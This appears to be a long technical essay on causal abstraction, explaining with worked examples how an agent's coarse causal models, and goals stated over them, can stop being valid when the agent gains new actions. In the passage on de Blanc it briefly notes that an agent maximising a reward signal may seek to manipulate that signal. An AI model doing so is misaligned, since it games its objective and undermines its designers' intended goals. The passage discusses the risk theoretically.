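# When an agent gains new actions: causal abstractions, allowed interventions and the goals stated over them

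## Causal models, allowed interventions and goals stated over coarse variables

A causal model is a description of a system that can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed part of it. Most systems can be described by many different causal models. A physicist could in principle model a litre of gas by tracking each of its roughly 10^22 molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict correctly what a fire does to a sealed tank. The temperature model is a causal abstraction of the molecular one, meaning a coarser causal model that predicts the same effects for a specified set of changes.

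The specified set of allowed interventions is easy to overlook, but it matters when an agent gains new actions. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a machine. It plans with coarse models, and its goals are usually stated in the same coarse terms, such as keeping a room at twenty degrees. If the agent later becomes able to do something outside the set, the coarse and fine models may no longer agree about what the new action does, and it is unclear what then happens to a goal stated in the coarse model. The definitions of agreement and disagreement come from work on causal modelling, and the part about goals comes from the theory of agents.

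### Two bulbs in a room

The basic object is the structural causal model. It consists of variables, an equation that gives each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over outside influences that the model leaves unexplained. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, illustrate it with a room that has a window and two light bulbs. B1 is 1 if the first bulb is shining and 0 if it is dark, B2 does the same for the second bulb, and L is 1 if there is light in the room. The equations are

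$$B_1 = E_1, \quad B_2 = E_2, \quad L = \mathrm{OR}(B_1, B_2, E_3)$$

where E1, E2 and E3 are the outside influences, each a fair coin. One can read the first two as whatever turns the bulbs on and off, and E3 as daylight through the window. The room is dark only if all three coins come up zero, so there is light with probability 7/8.

An intervention replaces the equations of one or more variables with chosen values and leaves every other equation unchanged. Unscrewing the first bulb, written do(B1 = 0), replaces the equation B1 = E1 with B1 = 0 and lowers the chance of light to 3/4. With both bulbs out, only the window can provide light, and the chance is 1/2.

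The people in this room cannot reach the light switch, and there are no curtains. They can only remove bulbs. To account for such limits, Rubenstein and colleagues make a list of allowed interventions part of the model, which has to predict correctly only for the interventions on that list. Here the allowed interventions are to do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. Forcing a bulb on, do(B1 = 1), is not allowed. The equations would still yield an answer for it (light, with certainty), but that answer need not be correct. Drawing curtains would act on E3, which is an outside influence and not a variable, so the model has no do-expression for it unless a variable is added.

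The list is also partially ordered. Someone who has removed the first bulb can then remove the second without undoing anything, so do(B1 = 0) lies below do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0). Neither do(B1 = 0) nor do(B2 = 0) lies below the other.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", such as those that involve variables and values under our control. Caring about an intervention is different from being able to carry it out, so it is useful to have a separate term, repertoire, for the set of interventions an agent can carry out. The list of allowed interventions is part of a model, whereas a repertoire belongs to an agent. In the bulb room the two sets are the same because Rubenstein and colleagues set it up that way.

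Interventions also differ from actions, because an intervention is a change to a model's equations and an action is something somebody does. The same do(B1 = 0) could stand for unscrewing the bulb or flipping the switch. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out that a variable such as "the patient had cataract surgery" covers surgeries performed at different times and places, by different surgeons with slightly different equipment. They describe a system as a set of available actions, each with the distribution of measurements that follows it, and ask for an explicit rule that assigns actions to interventions.

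A dialogue in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper shows why the rule for which actions count as which interventions must be fixed before the results are in. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A turns out to be stuck at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again until the numbers fit. Her rule counts an action as the intervention only if the result matches the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues show that under such a rule, every model that fits the data collected without interventions passes every test. They also prove that four conditions on the rule, which each look reasonable alone, together force this circular one, so anyone who wants causal models to be testable must give up at least one condition. The same applies to anyone who wants to know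 whether a new action has broken an abstraction. Without a rule fixed in advance, a defender of the coarse model can always reply that the agent did something else.

### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Rubenstein and colleagues connect a fine model X with a coarse model Y by means of two functions. The abstraction map, tau, gives the coarse state for each fine state: put in the motions of all the molecules and out come a temperature and a pressure. The intervention map, omega, gives the coarse intervention for each allowed fine intervention. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed fine intervention i,

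$$\tau\left(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\right) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

The left side is the distribution we get by intervening in the fine model and summarising the result with tau. The right side is the distribution we get by translating the intervention into coarse terms with omega and carrying it out in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern picture these as two routes up from the same low-level intervention that must end at the same place. An abstraction is valid if they do so for every allowed intervention. The entire distributions must match, not just their averages.

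Suppose the two bulbs in the bulb room sit in one ceiling fitting that comes down whole, so people can remove both bulbs or neither. Let the coarse variable S be 1 if at least one bulb is shining, and keep L as it was. Tau discards the information about which bulb is shining. With no intervention, S is 1 with probability 3/4, and there is light if S is 1 or daylight comes in. Omega maps doing nothing to doing nothing, and taking down the fitting to do(S = 0). In both models, the probability of light is 7/8 with the fitting up and 1/2 with it down. The joint distribution of S and L also matches, so the abstraction is valid, and anyone who cares only about light can ignore the fact that there are two bulbs.

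Two conditions on omega complete the definition. One is that omega must be surjective, so every allowed intervention in the coarse model corresponds to at least one allowed intervention in the fine one. If do(S = 1) were allowed in the coarse model without a corresponding fine intervention, a planner might well choose it even though no one in the room could bring it about.

Omega must also preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention can follow another without undoing it, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. Rubenstein and colleagues regard this as one of the core ideas of their paper. Because it is the less obvious requirement, they give two small examples of what happens without it. In both, X3 equals X1 + X2 plus noise, and the coarse model keeps only Y1 = X1 + X2 and Y2 = X3.

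In one example, X2 equals minus X1 when nobody intervenes, so their sum is zero. We can then pair no intervention in the detailed system with do(Y1 = 0) in the coarse one, and pair do(X2 = 0) in the detailed system with no intervention in the coarse one. Every distribution matches, but anyone who relied on this coarse model would conclude that somebody had intervened when nobody had, and the reverse.

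Requiring that doing nothing always correspond to doing nothing would rule that out, but the other example meets this requirement too. Here X1 is constant at 1 and X2 varies. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and omega maps this intervention to do(Y1 = 1). Setting X1 to 0 as well makes the sum 0, and omega maps the combined intervention to do(Y1 = 0). The second step adds to the first in the fine model but contradicts it in the coarse model, where Y1 would have to be 1 and 0 at once. Again all the distributions match. An agent that used such a model to plan in steps would judge a workable two-step plan impossible.

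*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still uses the definition, including its set of admissible interventions, as background. Beckers and Halpern consider it too permissive and define stricter relations, tau-abstraction and strong abstraction, in which tau alone determines omega. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on when to use each of the related notions, but they consider the requirement that both routes agree to be the fundamental rule in every case.

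### Goals over coarse variables

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world as the agent's ontology describes it. The ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains and how that world behaves. De Blanc's example is a thermostat-like agent whose goal is to keep a given region of space at a particular temperature.

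Such a goal is stated over a coarse variable, temperature. An arrangement of molecules is scored only by its temperature, so two arrangements with the same temperature are equally good. The agent uses the coarse model both to score outcomes and to predict which of its actions will lead to outcomes that score well.

A goal can instead be stated over the agent's own inputs, without referring to the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel, whatever the world behind the channel is made of. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want certain changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate. If he is right, goals worth having must refer to a description of the world, and that description is sometimes replaced.

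De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is not well defined in the new model of the world it has adopted. Suppose the temperature agent learned classical physics, in which the movement of atoms determines temperature, and then switches to a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may contain no reference to them. Before it can plan, the agent must work out how its old utility function relates to the new states, and de Blanc proposes a method for translating the function into the new model.

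In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems that arise for agents who are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the crisis as one in which valued objects turn out to be missing from "better" models. They suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, so our values can survive a radical change in what we believe about the low level. For example, people still wanted warm houses after the development of quantum mechanics in 1925. In a footnote, they also ask what happens to values if the high level shifts radically, but they don't answer the question.

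Both of these problems arise from a better theory, when a discovery changes the agent's picture of the world. A new ability can cause problems without any discovery. If somebody brings a ladder into the room with the single fitting, people can now unscrew one bulb and leave the other. The wiring hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything about light. A careful occupant could have written down the two-bulb model on the first day and calculated that removing one bulb gives light with probability 3/4. But the coarse model has no matching intervention. With one bulb out, S is 1 half the time, so the action is not equivalent to do(S = 0), do(S = 1) or doing nothing. The coarse model cannot give the right probability of light, because it gives 1/2 under do(S = 0), 1 under do(S = 1) and 7/8 with no intervention.

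In practice, new abilities and new beliefs tend to arrive together, since an agent usually learns something from a new tool. But an agent can gain one without the other, and de Blanc's formal treatment covers only new beliefs. He treats the sets of signals that pass between agent and world, including the agent's possible actions, as fixed by the agent's embodiment, and he mentions replaced sensors or motors at the end as something for others to consider. The ladder case may not even be a crisis, because the occupants have not adopted a new model and S still has a value in every state of the room.

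### Two questions about validity

By definition, new actions can invalidate an abstraction on which a goal rests, because the equation has to hold for every allowed intervention and a longer list may contain one for which it fails. Rubenstein and colleagues note that none of their own worked examples would remain exact if the fine model allowed a larger set of interventions. Every model fails somewhere outside the range it was built for, and engineers cope by switching to another. That works for prediction, because an engineer can check the new model against the world, but it is far from clear what an agent should check a replacement goal against. It also does not follow from the definition that the failure affects the goal itself, rather than only the predictions the agent makes in pursuing it.

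Whether a coarse model is valid depends on which interventions are allowed, and the set of actions available to the agent is a natural candidate. The model then needs only enough detail to cover what the agent can do, which is attractive for an agent with limited time and memory. But the same model of the same room would be valid for one person and invalid for her neighbour who has a ladder, and it would become invalid for her too if she bought one. An agent that judged its goals by this standard could invalidate the model over which they are stated by making itself more capable.

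The alternative is a set of allowed interventions that stays fixed when abilities change. The most demanding choice is every possible intervention on the fine variables. The variable S fails that standard even if nobody in the room ever owns a ladder. Temperature very likely fails it too, because the set includes pushing single molecules, and so would most other terms in which people state their goals.

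## How a new action breaks an abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their worked examples would stop being exact if the fine model allowed more interventions, but they don't explain how. The warning is too strong for one example, the bulb room. They prove that a modeller may drop any variable that affects nothing else in the model. L, which represents whether there is light, is such a variable because neither bulb depends on it. A model of the two bulbs alone therefore stays exact under any new intervention on the bulbs or the light. An intervention that includes L, such as do(B1 = 0, L = 1), becomes do(B1 = 0), and the bulbs behave the same way in both models.

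The warning does apply to a similar theorem about dropping variables that no allowed intervention touches. Suppose a finer model of the room had a separate variable D for daylight, and the modeller treated it as one of the outside influences because there were no curtains. If somebody then hangs curtains, closing them, do(D = 0), lowers the chance of light exactly as much as removing the first bulb. But the two interventions are not equivalent, since the first bulb still shines half the time when the curtains are closed. No intervention in the model with B1, B2 and L gives the joint distribution that closing the curtains produces.

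In their theorem about systems that settle down, whether a new action breaks the abstraction depends on the action. The fine model describes a system step by step, the coarse state is the one the system finally settles into, and the allowed interventions hold some components at constant values throughout. If an agent learns to push a component once and let go, the effect dies away and the system settles where it would have anyway, so the abstraction is still exact if omega maps the push to doing nothing. But if the agent learns to switch a component between 0 and 1 at every step, the system never settles, so tau cannot map its behavior to a coarse state.

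Most failures are less dramatic than that, and very small linear models are enough to show them.

### Actions with no coarse counterpart

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a theorem about averages. The fine model has n causes, W1 to Wn, and m effects, Z1 to Zm. Each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and the coarse model keeps only the average cause and the average effect. The theorem needs every cause to have the same total influence: if we add up the weights with which a cause enters all the effects, we must get the same number a for each cause. It also restricts the allowed interventions to those that set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. The coarse law is then

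$$\bar Z = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar W + \bar F$$

where the bars stand for averages and F is the noise.

Beckers and Halpern give this coefficient when they restate the theorem. Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m in both the theorem and its proof, leaving out a factor of n because their calculation uses the average of the causes instead of their sum. The theorem still holds, since an exact coarse model exists, but the printed coefficient gives wrong predictions. For example, with two causes and one effect, Z = W1 + W2 + F, we have a = 1, n = 2 and m = 1. If both causes equal 1, then Z is 2 plus noise, as the corrected law predicts, but the printed law gives 1 plus noise.

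For an invented example in this small model, let W1 and W2 be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, when nobody intervenes, and let the noise be independent of both. At first the agent can only set W1 and W2 together. Then it learns to set W1 alone, and carries out do(W1 = 0). W2 is still random, so the average is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. No coarse intervention matches this result. Intervening on the average would fix it at a single value, and intervening on Z would fix Z, which is still random here. Doing nothing doesn't match either, because the average would then be 1 a quarter of the time, whereas after do(W1 = 0) it never exceeds 1/2.

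In general, if an intervention leaves every coarse variable random, the only coarse do-intervention that could match it is doing nothing, as Rubenstein and colleagues note in passing.

The coarse law that Z equals twice the average plus noise still holds, so a person who carried out the new action and then measured the average could predict Z as well as before. But the action has no description in coarse terms, so a planner that considers only coarse interventions can neither choose it nor calculate its effects beforehand. One natural repair is to allow soft interventions, which change how a variable is determined without fixing its value. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends the definitions to cover them.

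The abstraction still fails if W2 is predictable rather than random. If W2 always equals 1 without intervention, do(W1 = 0) matches the coarse intervention that sets the average to 1/2. But someone can then set W2 to 0 as well, and omega no longer preserves order, as in the earlier example where X1 was constant at 1.

In a more realistic example from Beckers and Halpern, a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The voters are in three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model keeps the number of supporters in each group and who wins. It is a valid abstraction as long as the campaign can only choose advertisements. Beckers and Halpern say it is critical that the fine model does not allow interventions on single voters, because it is unclear which coarse intervention would correspond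 to making the third voter vote in favour.

A campaign that learned to bribe that one voter could therefore no longer use its coarse model. The first group's total would be at least 1 and otherwise uncertain, which matches neither a fixed total nor the situation with no bribe. A campaign that could bribe only whole groups would not have this problem, because buying all 33 votes sets the group's total to 33, which is a valid coarse intervention. Bribing a whole group therefore does less damage to the model than bribing one voter, even though it gives the campaign more power over the election.

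One response is to exclude interventions that could break the abstraction. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) groups the fine variables into clusters and represents each cluster with one coarse variable. It allows only interventions that set every variable in a cluster. In the paper's nutrition example, the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish form a cluster, and the coarse variable is calories, calculated as 4C + 9F + 4P. Setting all three translates into an intervention on calories. A cook could easily learn to change the fat alone, but the framework doesn't cover that intervention.

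### Actions with conflicting effects

A new action can also have an obvious coarse counterpart that gives the wrong prediction. The following example is invented too. Let

$$Z = 3W_1 + W_2 + F$$

and suppose that W1 and W2 always move together, because a single lever controls both of them. Whatever value the lever gives them is also their average, so Z is always 4 times the average plus noise. The coarse law is exact for every position of the lever and for leaving the lever alone.

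Then somebody takes the lever apart and can set the two causes separately. Leaving the noise aside, the results are as follows.

| W1 | W2 | Average | Z in the fine model | Z by the coarse law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

All four rows translate into the same coarse intervention, which sets the average to 1. The coarse model makes only one prediction for that intervention, so it can match at most one value of Z in the table. Fitting a new coefficient would not help, because a law that predicted Z correctly for the second row would be wrong for the other three.

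The fine model gives 3W1 + W2 and the coarse law gives 2W1 + 2W2, so the coarse law is off by W1 − W2, the difference between the two causes. The lever had kept this difference at zero. If an agent sets the two causes to only slightly different values, the error is small, which is one reason to measure the size of the error as well as classifying the abstraction as valid or invalid.

The theorem about averages rules out this kind of failure by requiring every cause to have the same total influence. The lever example violates this condition because its weights are 3 and 1. Its coarse law was valid only because the agent could not set the causes to different values, so it stopped being valid once the agent could. With equal weights, the law would have remained valid.

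The weighted average (3W1 + W2)/4 would have remained a valid summary, because it predicts Z correctly for every pair of settings. While the lever was intact, it equalled the ordinary average in every state, so no experiment with the lever could have distinguished them. An agent whose goal was to keep "the level of W" at 1 had no reason to decide which average it meant.

Total cholesterol in the blood is a real case of conflicting effects. It combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, with HDL, which lowers it. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that when experimenters assigned patients to diets to change their total cholesterol, some found that a higher total lowered the risk of heart disease and others found that it raised it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total, but they have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

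Xia and Bareinboim give numbers for a simplified version in which LDL and HDL are each either high (1) or low (0). Setting LDL high and HDL low gives a 0.9 probability of heart disease, and swapping them gives 0.1. Their total is 1 in both cases, so no coarse model can give both probabilities as the effect of setting the total to 1.

In their model, a poor diet makes each kind of cholesterol high with probability 0.9, and a good diet makes each high with probability 0.1. Total cholesterol would then be a valid summary for people who could change only their diet. On either diet, a total of 1 is equally likely to come from LDL or from HDL, so the risk at that total is always 0.5. The summary fails once somebody can set LDL and HDL separately, because the risk at a total of 1 is then 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which of the two is high. In the real trials, however, nobody had gained a new ability.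 The diets had differed all along, and the researchers had mistaken several interventions for one.

Xia and Bareinboim generalise from the example to what they call the abstract invariance condition. If two fine states have the same coarse state, the fine equations must lead from both to the same coarse result, whatever the outside influences are. The total fails because the equation for heart disease gives opposite results for the two ways of reaching a total of 1. The difference LDL − HDL passes because it groups the state where both are high with the state where both are low, and the risk is 0.1 in each.

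They prove that, for a given choice of clusters and summary, some coarse model agrees with the fine one about every intervention on whole clusters, and about counterfactual questions, if and only if the fine model, or one that gives the same answers to all such questions, satisfies the condition. The theorem does not cover interventions on part of a cluster, so an abstraction that satisfies the condition can still lack a counterpart for a new action. For example, the model with equal weights, Z = W1 + W2 + F, satisfies the condition, but do(W1 = 0) has no counterpart.

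### Actions that count as doing nothing

In Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions, tau determines omega, so the modeller does not choose it. To translate a fine intervention, we apply tau to every fine state compatible with it, then look for a coarse intervention that is compatible with exactly the resulting coarse states. If none exists, the fine intervention has no translation.

Their energy example shows how this rule can hide a change. An object near the ground has a velocity V, a height H and a mass M. The coarse model keeps only its kinetic energy and its potential energy, which tau calculates as

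$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}MV^2, \qquad P = 9.81\,MH$$

With velocity, height and mass all equal to 1, the kinetic energy is 0.5 and the potential energy is 9.81. If the agent sets the mass to 2 and changes nothing else, both energies double, to 1 and 19.62.

The intervention do(M = 2) sets the mass to 2 but doesn't restrict the velocity or the height, so every combination of energies that was possible before is still possible. Doing nothing is compatible with the same coarse states, so the rule translates do(M = 2) as doing nothing. An agent that planned with the coarse model would conclude that the new action leaves both energies unchanged. No adjustment of the model can fix this, because setting the mass to m gives energies of 0.5m and 9.81m, and the coarse distribution for doing nothing can match at most one value of m.

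We can call this an unregistered change. It arises because the rule depends only on which coarse states are possible, not how likely they are.

A second example from Beckers and Halpern uses abstract binary variables, which we can picture as three lamps, one in each of two rooms and one in the doorway that lights both. The coarse model keeps only whether each room is lit. If each lamp is on half the time, independently of the others, both rooms are dark with probability 1/8. Removing the doorway lamp raises this to 1/4. But the two rooms can still be lit or dark in any combination without that lamp, so the rule translates removing it as doing nothing.

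Under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, the modeller chooses omega and so need not translate do(M = 2) as doing nothing, but this does not fix the abstraction. If velocity and height vary, both energies vary too, and do(M = 2) has no counterpart, just like do(W1 = 0). If velocity and height are always 1, the energies after the change are certain to be 1 and 19.62, and the coarse intervention that sets them to those values matches do(M = 2). But that choice breaks the order requirement once the agent can also set the velocity and height. After doubling the mass, the agent could change the velocity, which in the coarse model would mean changing a kinetic energy that an earlier intervention has already fixed.

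The same action can also be reclassified in the other direction. The theorem about averages lets each cause be any real number. Setting W1 to 0 then leaves every average possible, because W2 can make up the difference, so Beckers and Halpern's rule translates do(W1 = 0) as doing nothing. They say that for this theorem the rule covers only the original interventions, but the rule as they define it also covers this one. Whether an action has no counterpart or counts as doing nothing therefore depends partly on the definition of abstraction. This matters in practice because an agent with no counterpart for an action at least has a reason to notice that its model doesn't cover it.

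All these calculations assume that the fine model is right about the new action. If it isn't, the conclusion that an abstraction has failed may be wrong too. For example, someone who climbs a ladder to unscrew one bulb might blow a fuse, which the two-bulb model doesn't account for. Jørgensen and colleagues raise a more general objection, that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress, because a coarse model gets its causal meaning from a finer one, which needs its own justification. They are less worried about artificial neural networks, where what counts as intervening on a neuron seems unambiguous.

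### Validity as the set of interventions grows

Not every new action breaks an abstraction, but the general result is about removing actions. If a coarse model is a valid abstraction for some set of allowed fine interventions, it is also valid for every subset, provided we shorten the coarse model's own list of allowed interventions to match.

To prove this, we check each condition in the definition. Let I be the larger set and J a subset of it. We keep tau unchanged, restrict omega to J, and keep only the coarse interventions that the restricted omega produces. For every intervention in J, intervening and then summarising still gives the same result as summarising and then intervening, because this held for everything in I. Omega is still surjective because we kept only the coarse interventions it produces. And if one intervention in J can follow another without undoing it, the same was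 true in I, so omega still preserves their order.

The result implies that an abstraction which fails for a set of interventions also fails for every larger set. Choosing a new omega after the agent gains an action does not help, because any omega that worked for the larger set would also have worked for the smaller one. So as long as the coarse list is updated to match, an agent that gains actions can lose valid abstractions but cannot gain any. An agent that loses actions may regain some. For example, S becomes a valid summary of the two bulbs again when the ladder's owner takes it home.

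An agent with few actions does not necessarily have better abstractions. Beckers and Halpern consider the extreme case where the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Suppose two unrelated models each have only one possible outcome. If tau sends every state of one model to the single outcome of the other, the two distributions match and each model is an exact transformation of the other. When so few interventions are allowed, validity is almost worthless. Lorenz and Tull make the same point more generally when they describe an abstraction as only "as strong as" the set of queries for which it holds. They also note that, at the other extreme, access to all do-interventions is enough to identify an entire causal model. So when an agent's abstractions fail, much of the agreement it loses may never have been tested very hard.

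The result has an exception when the list of coarse interventions stays fixed. Omega must be surjective, so a coarse model can be invalid merely because the agent cannot carry out one of the coarse interventions. A new action may let the agent carry it out and so make the model valid.

Suppose, for example, that the coarse list for the room with the single ceiling fitting must contain doing nothing, do(S = 0) and do(S = 1). While people can only take the fitting down, do(S = 1) has no physical counterpart, so the abstraction is invalid. It becomes valid when an electrician installs a switch that forces the first bulb on. With that bulb on, S is 1 and there is light with certainty, which is what the coarse model gives for do(S = 1). Every coarse intervention now has a physical counterpart, and all the distributions match. A switch that forced the first bulb off would have left do(S = 1) without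 a counterpart and added an action that the coarse model cannot describe.

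## The view that validity depends on what the agent can do

The most direct way to choose the allowed interventions is to allow those the agent can perform. A coarse model is then valid for an agent if it correctly predicts the effects of everything that agent can do, even if it is wrong about actions the agent can't take. We can call this indexing, because validity is indexed to the agent's set of possible actions.

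Beckers and Halpern mention the idea only briefly, in a remark about variables "under our control", but their election example shows its appeal. With 99 voters in three groups of 33, there are 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) possible combinations of individual votes, but only 34^3 = 39,304 possible combinations of group totals. A campaign that can only air advertisements needs only the totals, and loses nothing if its model cannot describe bribing a single voter.

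### The case for indexing

The indexed claim involves a fine model X, a coarse model Y, an abstraction map tau and an agent's repertoire R of interventions. Y is a valid abstraction of X under tau for that agent if some order-preserving intervention map omega satisfies the equation for an exact transformation for every intervention in R. The interventions allowed in Y are those that omega produces from R.

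When the agent gains an action, R grows and omega has to cover one more intervention. Tau and the equations of both models stay the same. The campaign's model can therefore become invalid without any change in the voters.

The main argument for indexing is that an agent that plans with such a model never chooses worse for lack of detail. Suppose its goal is a utility function u over coarse states. For every intervention i in the repertoire,

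$$\mathbb{E}_X\left[u(\tau(x)) \mid \mathrm{do}(i)\right] = \mathbb{E}_Y\left[u(y) \mid \mathrm{do}(\omega(i))\right]$$

because both sides average the same function over the same distribution. The two models therefore rank the agent's options identically. A campaign that wants to win will choose the same advertisements whether it calculates with 99 votes or with three totals, and a mistake about bribery can't mislead it while it is unable to bribe. A stricter standard would make it give up the totals and would not improve any of its decisions.

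Indexing validity to an agent's actions resembles agency theories of causation and the view that entropy depends on an agent's means of control. D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, also reject the idea of a single true causal description of a system, but they make causal knowledge relative to a subject's perspective and links with other subjects rather than to a list of actions.

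One limit of the argument from choice is that it shows only that a model is good enough for present purposes, which is easy to achieve if the agent can do very little. In Beckers and Halpern's example, the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. But as long as the campaign can only broadcast to everyone, it could group the voters alphabetically and the abstraction would still be exact, because each group's total would still have a definite distribution for each choice of advertisements.

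The difference appears once the campaign can show an advertisement to selected voters. If people decide independently and everyone in a group responds alike, a group's total depends only on how many members see the advertisement, so the campaign can keep its totals and add a count of viewers for each group. With alphabetical groups, the total would also depend on which members see it. By the indexed definition, the two groupings were equally valid until the campaign gained this ability, though most people would say the first was better all along.

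The argument also covers only the agent's own actions. Suppose a rival campaign learns to bribe individual voters. The first campaign's probabilities are now wrong, because some voters respond differently to its advertisements. But it can keep the three totals and estimate new probabilities for them, since the rival's bribes are an outside influence on the vote. If the first campaign gained the same ability, it would have an action that the totals cannot describe. So if validity is indexed to the agent's actions, bribery makes the totals invalid when the first campaign can do it, but not when only the rival can. This seems right for planning but odd if validity is supposed to be a fact about elections.

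### Three readings of "repertoire"

"What the agent can do" could mean its primitive actions, all sequences of those actions, or only the sequences it can find, and the choice matters even in tiny models.

In an invented example, two medicines are each harmless alone but together make a person ill half the time. In the fine model, D1 and D2 record which medicines the person has taken, and both are 0 if nobody intervenes. Illness H is 1 only if D1 and D2 are both 1 and a fair coin comes up 1. The coarse model keeps H but replaces D1 and D2 with T, which is 1 if the person has taken at least one medicine.

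If the agent has only the primitive actions, taking the first medicine or taking the second, the abstraction is valid because both actions correspond to do(T = 1) and neither makes anyone ill. If we add the sequence of taking one and then the other, the abstraction fails. After that sequence T is 1 and H is random, which no intervention in the model reproduces, since do(T = 1) gives no illness and any intervention on H would fix its value. Letting do(T = 1) stand for taking both medicines and do(T = 1, H = 0) for taking just one doesn't solve the problem, because taking the second medicine would then mean undoing an earlier intervention on H, which the order requirement forbids.

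So a list of primitive actions is incomplete for any agent that can act more than once. The list also depends on what we count as primitive, since swallowing a pill is a long series of muscle movements. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, similarly objects to treating each low-level choice of an agent as an intervention. He argues that if the choices are a robot's motor commands, the resulting interventions are not very interesting or meaningful.

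Including all sequences has the opposite problem. If the door of the bulb room is open, an occupant can use some sequence of steps and hand movements to go to a shop and bring back a ladder. On this reading, S was never valid for her, and buying the ladder gives her no new actions. Other sequences would build laboratory instruments that can move single atoms. For anyone with hands, materials and enough time, "all sequences" comes close to "everything physically possible", and hardly any coarse variable in daily use is valid for so large a set of actions.

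The remaining reading counts only the sequences that the agent can find. Suppose a woman is trying to open a safe with a four-digit code she doesn't know. She can press every key, and one of the 10,000 possible codes opens the safe. Her model is that the safe stays shut whatever she presses, which is a good model until she finds the code on a slip of paper. Learning the code adds to what she can do, even though her fingers and the keypad haven't changed. Practice can do the same, as when somebody learns to swim or pick a lock.

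This seems closest to what people mean by an ability, and Cohen gives it some support. He argues that an autonomous agent has to learn "intervention skills" as well as causal variables. These skills are policies (rules for choosing each next movement) that reliably change a chosen variable. But his formal definition is wider and includes all sequences of the agent's basic actions.

Counting only the sequences an agent can find also causes problems. At five seconds per attempt, trying every code takes about 14 hours, so whether a burglar can open the safe depends on whether he has a weekend or ten minutes. Even a single guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so the woman's model was never exactly right. An indexer who chooses this reading therefore needs a time limit and some tolerance for error, and the definition of abstraction provides neither. The reading also blurs the distinction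 between gaining a belief and gaining an ability, because the woman gains both when she reads the code.

### Building causal variables from actions

Most work on causal modelling assumes a scientist who already knows what the variables mean and what it is to intervene on them, but a robot knows neither. Cohen notes that existing frameworks don't indicate which policies count as interventions, and he proposes starting from the actions and working towards the variables.

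In Cohen's framework, an action is a transformation of a state space that maps each possible state of the system to the state that results when the agent runs a certain policy. After the agent has acted, a process unfolds without further interference and produces an outcome. His example is a robot with an arm and a camera that plays with dominoes. It can set up a row, place or remove a domino, put a barrier between two of them, and choose which one to push. The process consists of pushing the chosen domino and waiting for the dominoes to fall.

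The robot plans with a simplified model of all this. Let x be the map that gives the model's state for each detailed state s, and let y do the same for outcomes. With bars for the detailed system, Cohen's condition for an accurate model is that for every action a and every detailed state s,

$$x\left(\overline{\mathrm{do}}(a)(s)\right) = \mathrm{do}(a)\left(x(s)\right), \qquad y\left(\overline{\mathrm{proc}}(s)\right) = \mathrm{proc}\left(x(s)\right)$$

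The first equation covers the action and the second covers the process. Cohen calls a model that satisfies both veridical.

These are the same two routes as in Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, but they now begin with something the agent physically does, and they must agree from every starting state. This last requirement makes sequences of actions much simpler to handle. If the routes agree from every state for each of two actions, they also agree when the agent performs one after the other, because the second action starts in the state where the first ended.

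The medicine summary T fails this test even before we consider sequences. A person who has taken one medicine and a person who has taken both have the same T, but the same coin can leave one well and the other ill. An indexer could avoid this by removing states the agent cannot reach from the state space, but deciding which states the agent can reach raises the question about sequences again.

Cohen then asks when a relation between variables counts as a mechanism. Cohen looks for relations where, after some action, the outcome of one variable settles the outcome of another, and this remains true after many further actions. The first condition alone is too weak because, if the robot sets up the dominoes in exactly one way, only one outcome is possible and every variable trivially settles every other. A domino falls if the one before it falls, and this remains true when the robot removes dominoes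 or puts a barrier elsewhere in the row. It stops being true when the robot puts the barrier between those two dominoes.

In Cohen's account, an action behaves like an intervention if it invalidates exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one for the same variable. He calls such an action surgical. For example, putting a barrier in front of a domino replaces "it falls if its neighbour falls" with "it stays up", while the dominoes further along still respond to their own neighbours. Knocking over half the row while reaching for one domino is not surgical, because it invalidates several mechanisms at once.

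A mechanism is a relation that holds whatever the agent does, so giving the agent more actions can leave fewer mechanisms. Suppose the process always starts with a push on the first of ten dominoes, and a robot with a short arm can place barriers only in the first five gaps. Dominoes six to ten then either all fall or all stay up. The robot can describe them with a single variable, and "ten falls if six falls" holds whatever it does. With a longer arm, the robot can put a barrier between seven and eight, so six can fall while ten stays up. The relation is then no longer a mechanism for the robot, although the physics of the dominoes has not changed.

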